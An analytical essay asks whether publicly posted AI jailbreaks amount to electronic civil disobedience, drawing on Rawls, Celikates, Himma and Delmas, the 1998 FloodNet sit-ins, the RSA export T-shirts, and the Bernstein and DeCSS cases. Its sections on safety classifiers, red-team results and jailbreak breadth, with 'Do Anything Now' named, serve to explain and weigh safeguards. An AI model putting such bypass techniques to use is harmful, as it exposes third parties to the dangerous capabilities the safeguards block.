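# Publicly disclosed AI jailbreaks as electronic civil disobedience, and how disclosure norms should treat them

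## What counts as civil disobedience, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output its developer meant to block. Some people who find jailbreaks publish them, and some of them call this a protest against the restrictions or the companies that set them. That claim puts them close to civil disobedience, which is the principled, deliberate breaking of a law as a public act meant to change a law or policy, though definitions differ on the details. Electronic civil disobedience is the same practice carried out on computers or networks.

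Suppose a user posts a prompt on social media that gets a popular model to answer questions its developer blocks. The user calls the restrictions censorship and says the bypass was deliberate. Other people start copying the prompt. The developer could patch the weakness and say nothing, close the user's account, sue, pay a bounty, or answer the complaint. If a researcher had instead emailed the prompt to the developer's security team, the developer would have received the same technical information, and hardly anyone would think of suing. Whether the user deserves similar treatment depends on what sort of act the post is and what other people can do with the prompt.

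### Two definitions of civil disobedience

Most of the debate starts from the definition that the political philosopher John Rawls gives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law". The protester's aim is normally to change the law or government policy.

"Contrary to law" means that the protester will keep opposing the law even if the courts uphold it. Rawls distinguishes this from a test case, in which someone breaks a statute only to get a ruling on it. The protester may break the law under protest (direct disobedience) or some other law (indirect disobedience). Rawls thinks indirect disobedience is sometimes the only sensible option. For example, someone who objects to a harsh treason statute shouldn't commit treason, but can break traffic or trespass laws instead.

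The act is "political" because it addresses the majority that holds power and appeals to principles of justice that the community shares. Religious conviction or private morality may support the protester's claims, but neither can serve as the justification, and nor can self-interest alone. The act is "public" because the protester acts openly and gives "fair notice", much as a speaker does in a public forum. Rawls derives nonviolence partly from this comparison with speech, since injuring people is incompatible with addressing them, and he adds that any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. "Conscientious" is the hardest element to check from outside. Rawls says protesters must convince others of their sincerity by staying open and nonviolent and by accepting the legal consequences.

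An act can meet this definition and still be wrong. For it to be justified, Rawls wants the injustice to be substantial and clear, preferably a violation of equal basic liberties. Normal appeals to the majority should have failed, although the protester need not have exhausted every legal means. Where many groups have equally good claims, they may have to hold back so that their combined disobedience does not damage a just constitution. Rawls also says that some allowance is necessary for injury to innocent third parties, but he does not develop the point. This omission matters a good deal for jailbreaks, because most of the people at risk are not involved in the dispute.

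In *Civil Disobedience* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2012), Robin Celikates observes that philosophers have disputed virtually every element of Rawls's definition. He proposes a less demanding one: "an intentionally unlawful and principled collective act of protest" with the political aim of changing specific laws, policies or institutions. He deliberately leaves open whether the act must be public or nonviolent, whether its target must be a state institution, and whether the protester must accept punishment. He thinks these questions still matter when judging whether a particular act is justifiable.

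Rawls has laws and government policies in mind, so his definition is a poor fit for a protest against an AI company's usage policy. Celikates's definition refers to "institutions", which could include a company. His definition is broader than Rawls's in most respects, but it is narrower in requiring a collective act, and someone who posts a jailbreak alone does not obviously perform one.

In April 2010 the whistleblowing platform WikiLeaks published "Collateral Murder", footage of a US military air attack that killed civilians, which the soldier Chelsea Manning had supplied. Züger (2013), in *Re-thinking civil disobedience*, concluded that the publication meets Celikates's broad definition. WikiLeaks acted intentionally and on stated principles, it wanted political change, and the publication depended on a source, an organisation and its donors. Illegality was the least certain element, because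 US law generally allows a publisher to release secret material of public interest, and the clear breach was Manning's. The leak fails Rawls's stricter definition, which excludes covert acts, because it depended on secrecy, from the anonymous submission form to the organisation's opaque handling of what it received.

An act can fail Rawls's test and still be justified. He wrote for a "nearly just" democracy and accepted that militant resistance is sometimes right elsewhere. *Disaggregating Political Authority*, a reply to Celikates and other critics, argues that "nearly just" is a very high bar by the standards of most contemporary societies, so Rawls's restrictions apply less often than his critics suppose. Others prefer adding a second category to widening the definition of civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes "uncivil disobedience"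 as an umbrella term for principled disobedience that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. Its examples include hacktivism (illegal or legally doubtful hacking for political ends), though philosophers dispute that classification.

### What a jailbreak gets past

Developers protect their models in two main ways. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, so the refusal a user reads is the model's own output. They also use a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreaker who gets the model to drop its refusal may still be blocked by the classifier. With classifiers added, a harmful request must now get past several machine learning systems instead of one, as Ben Hayum explains in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (Center for a New American Security, 2026).

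*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes one such design from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced these with classifiers that judge the answer in light of the question. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second check that uses more. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none of their methods drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

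Such defences are unlikely to hold completely. Hayum reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model that June, it conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

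Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic knew the classifiers would also block harmless requests, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". By Anthropic's own account, then, a protester who complains that the safeguards obstruct legitimate work is partly right. The margin also makes many jailbreaks less serious, since a technique that unlocks only requests within the margin releases material that was probably harmless.

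Anthropic describes jailbreaks of this kind as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. But people use "universal" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a technique that consistently works on most target questions within a single domain. Hayum's example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. Someone who announces a universal jailbreak could mean either kind, and the two differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

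Capability gain, which is distinct from breadth, is what a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, already allow. Bypassing the safeguards can itself make a model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Because one jailbreak reduced the score much less than the other, they cautiously concluded that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce it even less.

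### Full, coordinated and private disclosure

Software security has terms for how much the finder of a flaw makes public. CERT/CC, a centre that helps finders and vendors deal with each other, describes full disclosure in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* as the release of everything about a flaw, including proof-of-concept code. A finder who does this without waiting for a fix gives attackers and defenders the same information at the same time. For a jailbreak, the equivalent of proof-of-concept code is the working prompt. Limited disclosure withholds such details to slow attackers down. A jailbreaker can do this by describing a technique in general terms or showing only a harmless result.

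In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and suggests a publication date. Under CERT/CC's model, the two sides then negotiate, sometimes through a third party. Publication follows a fix or an agreed delay. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a survey on the disclose.io blog, gives 90 days as the usual baseline. Many people still use the older name, "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC finds it too vague because informing the vendor may not help users, who need a fix.

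A finder can also report a jailbreak privately and never publish it. The report may go to the developer, for instance through the programme Anthropic opened on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, or to a government, which has powers over the product that the finder lacks. Even if the finder acts from deep conviction, a private report is not civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, because it is addressed to a few engineers or officials rather than to the public.

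### Obtaining, publishing and using

People arguing about jailbreaks often don't distinguish between obtaining blocked output, publishing the method, and using the output to do harm. Different people may do these things, months apart, and a reason to tolerate one may not justify tolerating another.

A person who obtains blocked output defies the developer's restriction. If they object to the restriction itself, the act resembles direct disobedience. But it usually happens in a private conversation with the model, so the public learns nothing unless the person talks about it. It may also harm nobody if the output stays in that conversation.

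Publishing the method turns the act into a message, but it also gives every reader the same prompt, whatever they want it for, and the publisher cannot control how they use it. A protester can reduce that risk by posting proof that the jailbreak works and sending the prompt only to the developer. This weakens the protest because readers have to take part of the claim on trust, but that is a much smaller problem than giving strangers a dangerous method.

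Using a jailbroken model's output to do harm takes further steps and often skills that the publisher never had. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network with the model's help commits his own crime. The publisher's share of the blame depends on how much the prompt added to what the attacker could already do and how foreseeable the use was. Anthropic has likewise proposed severity scores that separate what a jailbreak unlocks from how easily people can obtain it and turn it into an attack.

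### Six questions for each case

1. Does the act break a law or other binding rule? Both definitions require unlawfulness. A company's terms of service may bind its users without being a law, so a jailbreak that breaches only those terms fits neither definition on a strict reading.

2. Is the act public, and is the actor answerable for it? A pseudonymous post is open to read while its author stays out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists accept covert acts if the person claims responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents on US surveillance. Advance notice is a harder demand. Critics point out that the authorities can simply stop activists who announce a trespass, and a developer with early warning can patch a jailbreak before anyone sees it work.

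3. Does the act address a stated law or policy? "Blocking questions about this subject is wrong, for these reasons" names something that a developer or legislature could change. A boast about having beaten the safeguards does not, even if its author dislikes them. It matters too whether the explanation came with the act or only after criticism.

4. Who else may be harmed? The answer depends on the capability gain and breadth of the jailbreak, on whether the actor published the prompt or only described it, and on whether a fix existed by then.

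5. Does the actor accept the consequences? For a jailbreaker these may run from a closed account to a lawsuit or a prosecution. Rawls treats acceptance as evidence of sincerity, while some of his critics think it unreasonable to expect it of people who face ruinous fines or very long sentences.

6. Did the actor try ordinary channels first? AI companies have often made this difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel at all, while only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. A protester may need a different channel anyway. Security teams take reports of flaws in the safeguards,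 and someone who thinks the safeguards should not exist has to take that complaint to whoever sets the policy.

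## The virtual sit-ins of 1998 and the dispute over illegal protest online

Activists argued about civil disobedience on computer networks long before anyone jailbroke a language model. The term "electronic civil disobedience" comes from the Critical Art Ensemble, an artists' collective formed in Tallahassee, Florida, in the late 1980s. Its *Electronic Civil Disobedience* (1996), which began as part of a 1994 art installation, argues that occupying a building no longer disrupts a government or a large company much, because the staff can move and the information keeps flowing. It proposes that protesters block the information instead.

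The Ensemble took its methods, trespass and blockage, from ordinary sit-ins, but it proposed small cells of four to ten people rather than a mass movement. In each cell, activists and hackers would work together to shut an institution out of its own data and then bargain. The Ensemble said they should avoid any site that works like a hospital emergency room. If they targeted a drug company, they should block its research or marketing databases, but not the data it needs to make and distribute medicines. They should not destroy data or attack individual employees. In turn, the Ensemble wanted the law to punish such acts no more severely than offline civil disobedience.

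These limits are less firm than they look. The same essay offers "more radical cells" the option of taking data hostage and crashing systems, which it calls electronic violence. Blocking a company's research data until the company gives in is already close to taking the data hostage. The proposal also leaves out the appeal to a shared sense of justice, which Rawls thought central to civil disobedience. A cell that can make a policy too expensive to keep doesn't need to convince anyone that the policy is wrong.

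### FloodNet

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice was much more public and supported the Zapatistas, a rebel movement in the southern Mexican state of Chiapas that had seized several towns on New Year's Day 1994. Rhizome's *Tactical Poetics* describes the first protest, which an Italian group called the Anonymous Digital Coalition organised after a paramilitary group massacred 45 people in the village of Acteal. The coalition asked people to reload five websites by hand for one hour on 29 January 1998, choosing sites it saw as symbols of Mexican neoliberalism.

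Ricardo Dominguez, a former member of the Ensemble, then automated the method with Carmin Karasic, Brett Stalbaum and Stefan Wray. They called themselves the Electronic Disturbance Theater and their tool FloodNet. A participant opened a web page with a small program that kept reloading the target site for as long as the window stayed open. With enough participants, the traffic would slow the site without anyone breaking into the server. Participants could also enter their own phrases, so that the target's error log would record messages such as "human rights not found".

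The Theater's first action, in April 1998, targeted the website of Mexico's president, Ernesto Zedillo, for 24 hours. Dominguez reported 8,141 hits and said many people had found the site unresponsive. That is fewer than six hits a minute, which would hardly slow a server. Either the hits were something other than page reloads or the slowdown had another cause.

An eight-hour action in September was far larger. Perhaps 10,000 people took part, and at the peak they sent an estimated 600,000 requests a minute to each of the websites of Zedillo, the Pentagon and the Frankfurt Stock Exchange. The Pentagon responded by redirecting the protesters' browsers to its own program, which reloaded an empty window until they had to restart. A Defense Department spokesperson told *Wired* that staff had known of the plan and prepared for it. The Theater considered the Pentagon's response an illegal use of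 military power for law enforcement.

The Theater had given the kind of fair notice Rawls asks for, and the Pentagon used it to defeat the sit-in. But the sit-in may still have worked as protest. According to Rhizome, the Theater mainly wanted to show that thousands of people were watching and stood with the Zapatistas, and it could do that without taking a website down.

Critical Art Ensemble disliked this development. In a 1999 essay, reprinted in its book *Digital Resistance*, the group complained that electronic civil disobedience had become a public spectacle and said that it belonged underground. It argued that activists cannot outspend companies and governments in a fight over media coverage, and that talk of electronic threats frightens voters into supporting harsher policing. The group also thought secrecy would limit the harm, because an agency attacked in public has to respond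 quickly and may hit people who had nothing to do with the attack, whereas an agency under quiet pressure has time to find the people responsible.

That last argument is serious, but it concerns only harm from the agency's response. Secrecy does not protect people who depend on the blocked data, and it denies them the chance to object. A secret campaign also fails Rawls's requirement that civil disobedience be public. The Ensemble coined the term "electronic civil disobedience," but the Theater's sit-ins fit it better.

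### Does blocking a website suppress speech?

Some hackers thought the Theater was too gentle. Karasic recalled that they called its use of technology "wimpy" and would rather have closed the target sites or rewritten them. Members of the Cult of the Dead Cow, a US hacker group, argued by contrast that a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a site until other people cannot use it, violates the target's freedom of expression. They thought hacktivists who campaign against censorship should not use such attacks, however good their cause.

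The objection is most convincing when the target is a private person. In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that blocking a citizen's website infringes her moral right to speak, even though her legal right usually protects her only against the government. A president or a defence ministry has plenty of other ways to reach the public. The Electrohippies, a British group that ran virtual sit-ins, defended blocking the websites of the White House and 10 Downing Street on similar grounds, saying that neither site provided an essential service.

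Defenders of FloodNet reply that a sit-in is symbolic. This argument is persuasive as long as the site stays mostly reachable, since the target then loses very little speech, but it weakens as the sit-in becomes more effective. The number of participants matters too. A voluntary sit-in needs thousands of people who care enough to join, so its size is some evidence of public support, whereas one person who controls thousands of hijacked computers can produce the same traffic alone.

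A published jailbreak silences nobody, so this objection does not apply to it. But one person can find and post a jailbreak, so the public cannot infer from its success how many people share the complaint.

### Lawful, ambiguous and illegal protest

The Theater believed FloodNet was legal, while internet security experts at the time thought it might violate US federal law. The political scientist Alexandra Samuel (2004), in *Hacktivism and the Future of Political Participation*, covers such cases by defining hacktivism as the "nonviolent use of illegal or legally ambiguous digital tools" for political ends. She uses "online activism" for legal acts such as online petitions and fundraising, and reserves "civil disobedience" for offline lawbreaking such as lunch-counter sit-ins. Hacktivism differs from cyberterrorism in being nonviolent, and from ordinary hacking in having a political purpose.

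Within hacktivism, Samuel distinguishes three types, which differ in how much legal risk people take and whether they can be identified:

- Political crackers do things that are clearly illegal, such as defacing websites or stealing information. They work alone or in small groups and hide behind untraceable pseudonyms.
- Performative hacktivists, including the Electronic Disturbance Theater, come from art and left-wing activism. They stage virtual sit-ins and parody websites, which are legally ambiguous, and generally use real names or traceable pseudonyms.
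- Political coders write software for political purposes, for example to get around internet censorship. They too work in legally ambiguous territory and accept some accountability.

A virtual sit-in is ambiguous because real people are loading a public page, which anyone may do, but they are doing it together to slow the server down. German courts disagreed about one that activists held in June 2001 against the airline Lufthansa over its part in deportations. A Frankfurt court convicted one of the organisers, Andreas-Thomas Vogel, and an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2006. In a book excerpt published by Boing Boing (2014), Molly Sauter calls the Vogel case the first international precedent to recognise the legal and philosophical arguments of such activists. The ruling gives protesters elsewhere little protection, and Rhizome notes that the authorities now prosecute this sort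 of activity aggressively.

Whether the sit-ins were legal matters because civil disobedience requires breaking the law. If the Theater was right that they were entirely legal, they were lawful protests with a misleading name, and defending them doesn't require a theory of civil disobedience. If the security experts were right, the participants may have broken the law without meaning to, whereas Rawls and Celikates are both describing deliberate lawbreaking.

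Legality is also a poor guide to harm. Samuel treats defacing a website as clearly illegal and a virtual sit-in as legally ambiguous. Himma thinks defacement usually does less damage than a denial-of-service attack, because changing a few words on a government page embarrasses the agency, while overloading the site keeps everyone out. A protester who picks the legally safer method may therefore do more harm to bystanders.

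### Policy circumvention

While most protesters want to get a law or policy changed, political coders often try to make it ineffective, which Samuel calls policy circumvention. Software that lets people in China read blocked websites works even if officials never change their minds about censorship. The program that unscrambled DVDs is another example of political coding. Samuel finds that the strategy succeeds when political entrepreneurs drive it, they have little to lose if it fails, and repression would be very damaging politically.

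Much of this fits a published jailbreak. While it works, it removes the developer's restriction for everyone who copies it, whether or not the developer listens to the complaint. Someone whose attempt fails loses almost nothing. But the developer can also suppress the protest easily, by fixing the weakness without having anyone arrested or even commenting.

Circumvention makes it harder to call a jailbreak civil disobedience. Someone who publishes a bypass so that others can get blocked answers succeeds even if the public never considers the policy, while someone who publishes it to show that the policy is foolish needs public attention. The same post can serve both purposes, so readers can't tell from the prompt alone which one the author cared about. The accompanying explanation is better evidence, as is whether a harmless demonstration would have made the point equally well.

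### When is hacktivism justified?

Mark Manion and Abby Goodrum offered an early defence of hacktivism in *Terrorism and Civil Disobedience*. They thought it could help overcome political injustice and widen participation in democracy, but worried that it might degenerate into terrorism or into breaking into systems "for kicks or cash". In a related article of 2000, they set conditions to distinguish hacktivism from these activities. Hacktivists must be nonviolent, must not injure people, damage property or act for profit, and must have an ethical motive and be ready to accept responsibility for the outcome.

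Their example is Eugene Kashpureff, who diverted visitors from InterNIC, then the main registry of internet domain names, to protest its policies. He did so under his own name and went to jail. But he sent the visitors to AlterNIC, a rival registry he ran. He may have been sincere, but the protest also advertised his business, so it is doubtful that he met the condition about profit. Jailbreakers who gain followers, clients or job offers from their posts raise the same doubt.

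FloodNet does better, since its organisers used their own names and nothing suggests that they acted for money. Whether they avoided damage depends on how damage is defined. An effective sit-in against a company will almost always fail the test if lost access or lost business counts as damage to property, but if only destroyed data counts, the test permits blockades that cost a company millions. It is also hard to assess whether the organisers were willing to accept punishment, since they did not think they had done anything punishable.

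Himma is stricter. He assumes a legitimate democracy, where people can publish their views without breaking the law and where someone who breaks it claims more influence than her fellow citizens have. He weighs whether the protesters act openly, hold a plausible position, can justify it thoughtfully, and are likely to advance the debate. He rejects any act that significantly harms innocent third parties or whose participants hide their identities to escape the legal consequences.

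Himma's argument about third parties applies even when the protesters are right. He discusses opponents of a ban on affirmative action in Washington State who blocked a highway bridge for hours. He agreed with them about the ban, but points out that someone stuck in the traffic could have lost a job or missed urgent medical care. Where reasonable people disagree, he thinks it is arrogant to impose such risks on strangers for the sake of one's own opinion. Reasonable people also disagree about how far AI companies should restrict their models, so Himma's principle would let a jailbreaker argue against the restrictions, but not release a method that exposes strangers to a serious risk.

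One problem with Himma's principle is that it favours existing policy, because most protest movements begin with a position that many reasonable people reject. This effect is weaker when a protest does little harm to bystanders, because he rules out only significant harm to them. But inconvenience can also count against a protest, and he faults the people on the bridge for deliberately causing a good deal of it based on a view they may not have thought through. His principle would probably permit FloodNet to slow a president's information page, but would raise more doubt about targeting a stock exchange, where other people's money is at stake.

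Himma distinguishes claiming responsibility from accepting it, since a group can sign its work and still keep its members' names from the police. The distinction is sound, but he wrongly uses the Electronic Disturbance Theater as an example, because its founders are publicly known by name and Samuel counts the group among hacktivists who make themselves accountable.

### Delmas's alternative

In *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that Himma, Manion and Goodrum all apply a theory of street protest to the internet, which lacks public spaces like streets. Demonstrators can stand on the pavement outside a company's headquarters, but she sees no lawful equivalent online. She compares complaining on a personal blog to shouting from one's living room, and notes that companies control the platforms that reach a larger audience. She also doubts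 that online governance is sufficiently just to deserve the respect Rawls expects protesters to show.

This argument is less convincing for jailbreaks than for the sit-ins of 1998. A critic can now reply to an AI company on social media and reach its followers without trespassing, although the platform can still remove the reply.

Delmas also objects to how Himma judges political causes. Himma accepts protests for human rights but dismisses the hacker principle that all information should be free as a fringe view, incompatible with privacy and property. Delmas calls this restriction arbitrary, because new forms of protest may respond to new kinds of injustice. She has a point, but Himma's complaint about the slogan still holds, because taken literally it covers medical records. A jailbreaker who says no model should refuse anything has a similar problem, and would do better to name the unjustified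 refusals.

Widening the definition, as Celikates does, doesn't satisfy Delmas either. Many hacktivists enjoy being pranksters or villains and have no wish to look civil. She therefore proposes five categories of electronic resistance, each with its own standard of justification:

- Vigilantes punish alleged wrongdoers themselves. Delmas thinks this is mostly unjustified. After the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the hacker collective Anonymous published the home address of an officer who turned out to be the wrong man.
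- Whistleblowers reveal misconduct. When they leak government secrets, they should expose something serious, take care to limit the harm, and try lawful channels first.
- Guerrilla communicators subvert advertising and other media. If they harm nobody, their work only needs to have some value.
- Electronic humanitarians give people tools against censorship and surveillance, which is often easy to justify.
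- Electronic civil disobedients break the law as part of a public movement. Her best example is the campaign for open access to research and culture.

Delmas says the categories overlap, but they are still useful because a protest that fails as civil disobedience may be defensible as something else. A jailbreaker might claim to be an electronic humanitarian who gives people a tool against censorship. Delmas recognises that terrorists can also use encryption tools, but argues that this does not make it wrong to provide them. However, her main examples are tools for dissidents whose governments watch and silence them. An AI company that blocks instructions for making a weapon is not watching and silencing its users in that way, so her argument does not apply to every jailbreak.

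### Can an anonymous protester respect the law?

Himma gives two reasons why protesters should accept punishment. Doing so shows that they act on principle, since few people would go to jail for a prank, and it reassures the public that the offence is an exception. Both reasons concern what accepting punishment demonstrates. *Anonymity, fidelity to law, and digital Civil disobedience* (2023) stays within the liberal theory of civil disobedience but argues that hacktivists need not accept the legal consequences, because they can show fidelity to law in other ways that serve the same function.

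Protesters could do this by explaining in advance what they will do and where they will stop, forgoing profit, choosing the least harmful method available, and ending the action if it starts to hurt people. A lasting pseudonym also helps. Samuel treats the choice between a real name, a pseudonym and anonymity as a claim about which community one answers to. Unlike someone with a new account, someone who has used the same handle for years has a reputation to lose among people who know it.

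The size of the penalties supports this argument, because refusing to risk a long prison sentence is weak evidence of insincerity. In a 1995 lecture, the Ensemble complained that offline civil disobedience in the United States usually led to a $25 fine and a night in jail, while electronic trespass meant jail on a first offence. Delmas reports that Aaron Swartz, who downloaded millions of academic articles, faced up to 35 years in prison.

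Other philosophers prefer a separate name for anonymous protest. In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic use the title phrase for anonymous, covert disruption, which they find fits badly into the traditional framework of civil disobedience.

When protesters accept responsibility, anyone they injure also knows whom to ask for an explanation or compensation, which no display of sincerity can replace. This matters little when the worst result is a slow website, but it matters much more when a protester publishes a method that strangers can use to hurt people, so the case for staying anonymous is weaker there.

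## Publishing forbidden code: encryption software and the DVD descrambler

A published program is a closer precedent for a published jailbreak than FloodNet is, because it works for anyone who has a copy, even after the protest ends. FloodNet slowed a website only while people kept FloodNet running. In the two best-known cases of published programs, which began in the 1990s, opponents of US export controls circulated short encryption programs, and the hacker magazine *2600* published a program that unscrambled DVDs.

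### The T-shirt as a munition

Encryption software turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the mid-1990s the US government kept it on the same export list as battleships and land mines. As David Loundy explained in his column *Roadside T Shirt*, exporting it required a State Department licence, and "export" included disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States. The government feared that encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies and terrorists from its intelligence agencies. A grand jury spent more than two years investigating Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on the theory that posting it to an internet discussion group made him an arms dealer. The Justice Department then dropped the investigation.

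The rules also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. When Phil Karn applied for a licence to export the book *Applied Cryptography*, the State Department told him he didn't need one. But it refused to let him export a disk containing the code printed in the book, and refused again on appeal, although he explained that people could easily scan the pages into a computer.

Protesters made fun of this distinction. Adam Back, a British programmer, had squeezed the RSA encryption method into three lines of code, which people added to their emails as a signature. In *BIO-MUNITION* (1995), he announced pictures of a tattoo of it. Joel Furr sold a T-shirt printed with the program and a machine-readable bar code of it. Merriman (1995), in *RSA T-shirt*, reported that the bar code scanned. Lippard (2008), in *When t-shirts, coffee tables, and screws are munitions*, recalled owning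 another shirt with RSA code in the shape of a dolphin, which he could take abroad, unlike the bar code. There was also a French version aimed at French law, according to Software Heritage, an archive of source code. The idea returned in 2026 during the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

One seller advertised the shirt as a "classic example of civil disobedience". Henson (1995), in *Over 350 RSA/Perl 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped*, warned buyers that they would become criminals if a foreigner saw them wearing it, and offered a refund to anyone who got arrested. A quarter of the profits went to Zimmermann's defence fund. Henson also claimed that the government had classified the shirt as a munition. That claim is doubtful, because two months later another protester was still preparing to ask for a ruling.

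That protester was Raph Levien, who drafted a formal request to the State Department, with two shirts enclosed, in *CJR for perl-RSA t-shirt* (Levien, 1995). He described the shirt as "machine readable as well as machine washable". In a 1997 post, *Re: Civil Disobediance*, Back said that officials never answered. Back supposed that a refusal would have invited mockery, while permission would have led to requests for floppy disks and bigger programs.

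By then about 3,000 shirts had sold, and Back thought many thousands of people had exported the code. One website sent it abroad with a protest letter and kept a public log of the exporters. Back had divided PGP into 713 pieces so that people could each export one. But the results disappointed him. He had hoped somebody would use the code to ridicule the regulations in the press, and so far officials had mostly ignored it.

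### What the Bernstein case decided

Daniel Bernstein took the government to court instead. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, which builds an encryption system around a one-way hash function, a formula whose output does not reveal its input. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because a hash function could easily be turned into an encryption system, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. His code made the point without including the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a reader with some expertise added one.

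The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his code and even his instructions in English. It later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued and won in the district court, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one.

Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The licensing rules therefore restrained speech before publication, and they lacked proper safeguards. Officials had unlimited discretion, they could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and no court could review the result. The government replied that code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher rejected this argument because computers would soon respond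 to spoken commands, and the same reasoning would then let the government censor ordinary speech for its "functional" effects.

The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in the ideas it contains.

Fletcher's opinion was much narrower than its common summary, "code is speech". She said that a good deal of software is not expressive at all, and she objected to a licensing system with almost no limits, not to all restrictions on code. The court later withdrew her opinion and agreed to rehear the case, so it is not a binding precedent. Bernstein was also not practising civil disobedience, because he asked for permission and then sued, without first breaking the law.

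### DeCSS and the links

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which only players with licensed keys could undo. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms extracted the keys from a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that made unscrambled copies. Johansen said he wanted to play DVDs on computers running the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player at the time. Norwegian prosecutors charged him, but the courts acquitted him.

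In November *2600* posted the program, DeCSS, on its website with an article about it. The editor, Eric Corley, said his readers expected to see the evidence. Eight studios sued in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to offer technology to the public if it is designed mainly to get around the access controls on copyrighted works. On 20 January the court ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS until the trial.

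Corley took the program down, but he kept linking to other sites that had it and urged readers to post more copies. By July his list had almost 500 links. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded that the defendants called this "electronic civil disobedience". According to the Digital Media Law Project, Corley's two original co-defendants had settled that spring, so only he and his company were still fighting the case.

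The label "civil disobedience" didn't fit very well. Posting the program was clearly illegal, but Corley had stopped doing that. He applied the label to his links, which might have been lawful. The preliminary order covered posting and not linking, so nobody claimed that the links violated its letter, and Kaplan thought their status under the DMCA had been "somewhat uncertain". But he saw the linking as a deliberate attempt to defeat the purpose of the order, and in August he banned both the posting and the links.

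The judge worried that a ban on links could make website owners afraid to link to anything. He therefore held that a person is liable only if there is clear and convincing evidence that they knew the linked site contained the forbidden program, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and linked to it in order to spread it. Corley met all three conditions. He had told his readers where to get DeCSS and had checked that the sites seemed to have it.

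### Speech or tool?

Corley argued that the First Amendment protected DeCSS because it was speech. Kaplan agreed that code expresses ideas, but he didn't think this settled the matter. Congress wanted to stop people from bypassing access controls, whatever ideas the program conveyed. He therefore applied a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under this test, the government may restrict conduct that is partly speech if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict speech much more than it needs to. It made no difference whether the programmers wanted to play DVDs on Linux or get films for free.

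Kaplan's main worry was how quickly the program could spread. He compared an illegal printing press to a poisoned well, which the authorities can find and close, and DeCSS to a contagious disease, because everyone who received it could pass on a perfect copy. He limited his ruling to rules that target what a program does, and to programs that circumvent controls on copyrighted works where there is no other practical way to prevent infringement. A court would not necessarily treat a jailbreak the same way, and whether the DMCA covers AI safeguards at all is a separate question.

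There was little direct evidence of harm. The studios conceded that they couldn't identify a specific case of someone unscrambling a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Their expert had found a stranger in a chat room who swapped a copy of *The Matrix* for *Sleepless in Seattle*, and the exchange took about six hours. But advertisements for unscrambled films had multiplied soon after the program appeared. Kaplan also thought that publication was harmful in itself, like printing the combination of a bank vault in a newspaper, because the bank has to change the combination even if nobody tries to open the vault.

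In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld the ban. Corley's side compared code to a recipe, which is speech even though it tells people what to do. The judges replied that a recipe has no effect until someone reads, understands and follows it, while DeCSS needs only a click. They compared the ban to one on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be legitimate even if some keys carried slogans. They admitted that any decision would either impair some communication or tolerate some unlawful copying, and they left that choice to Congress.

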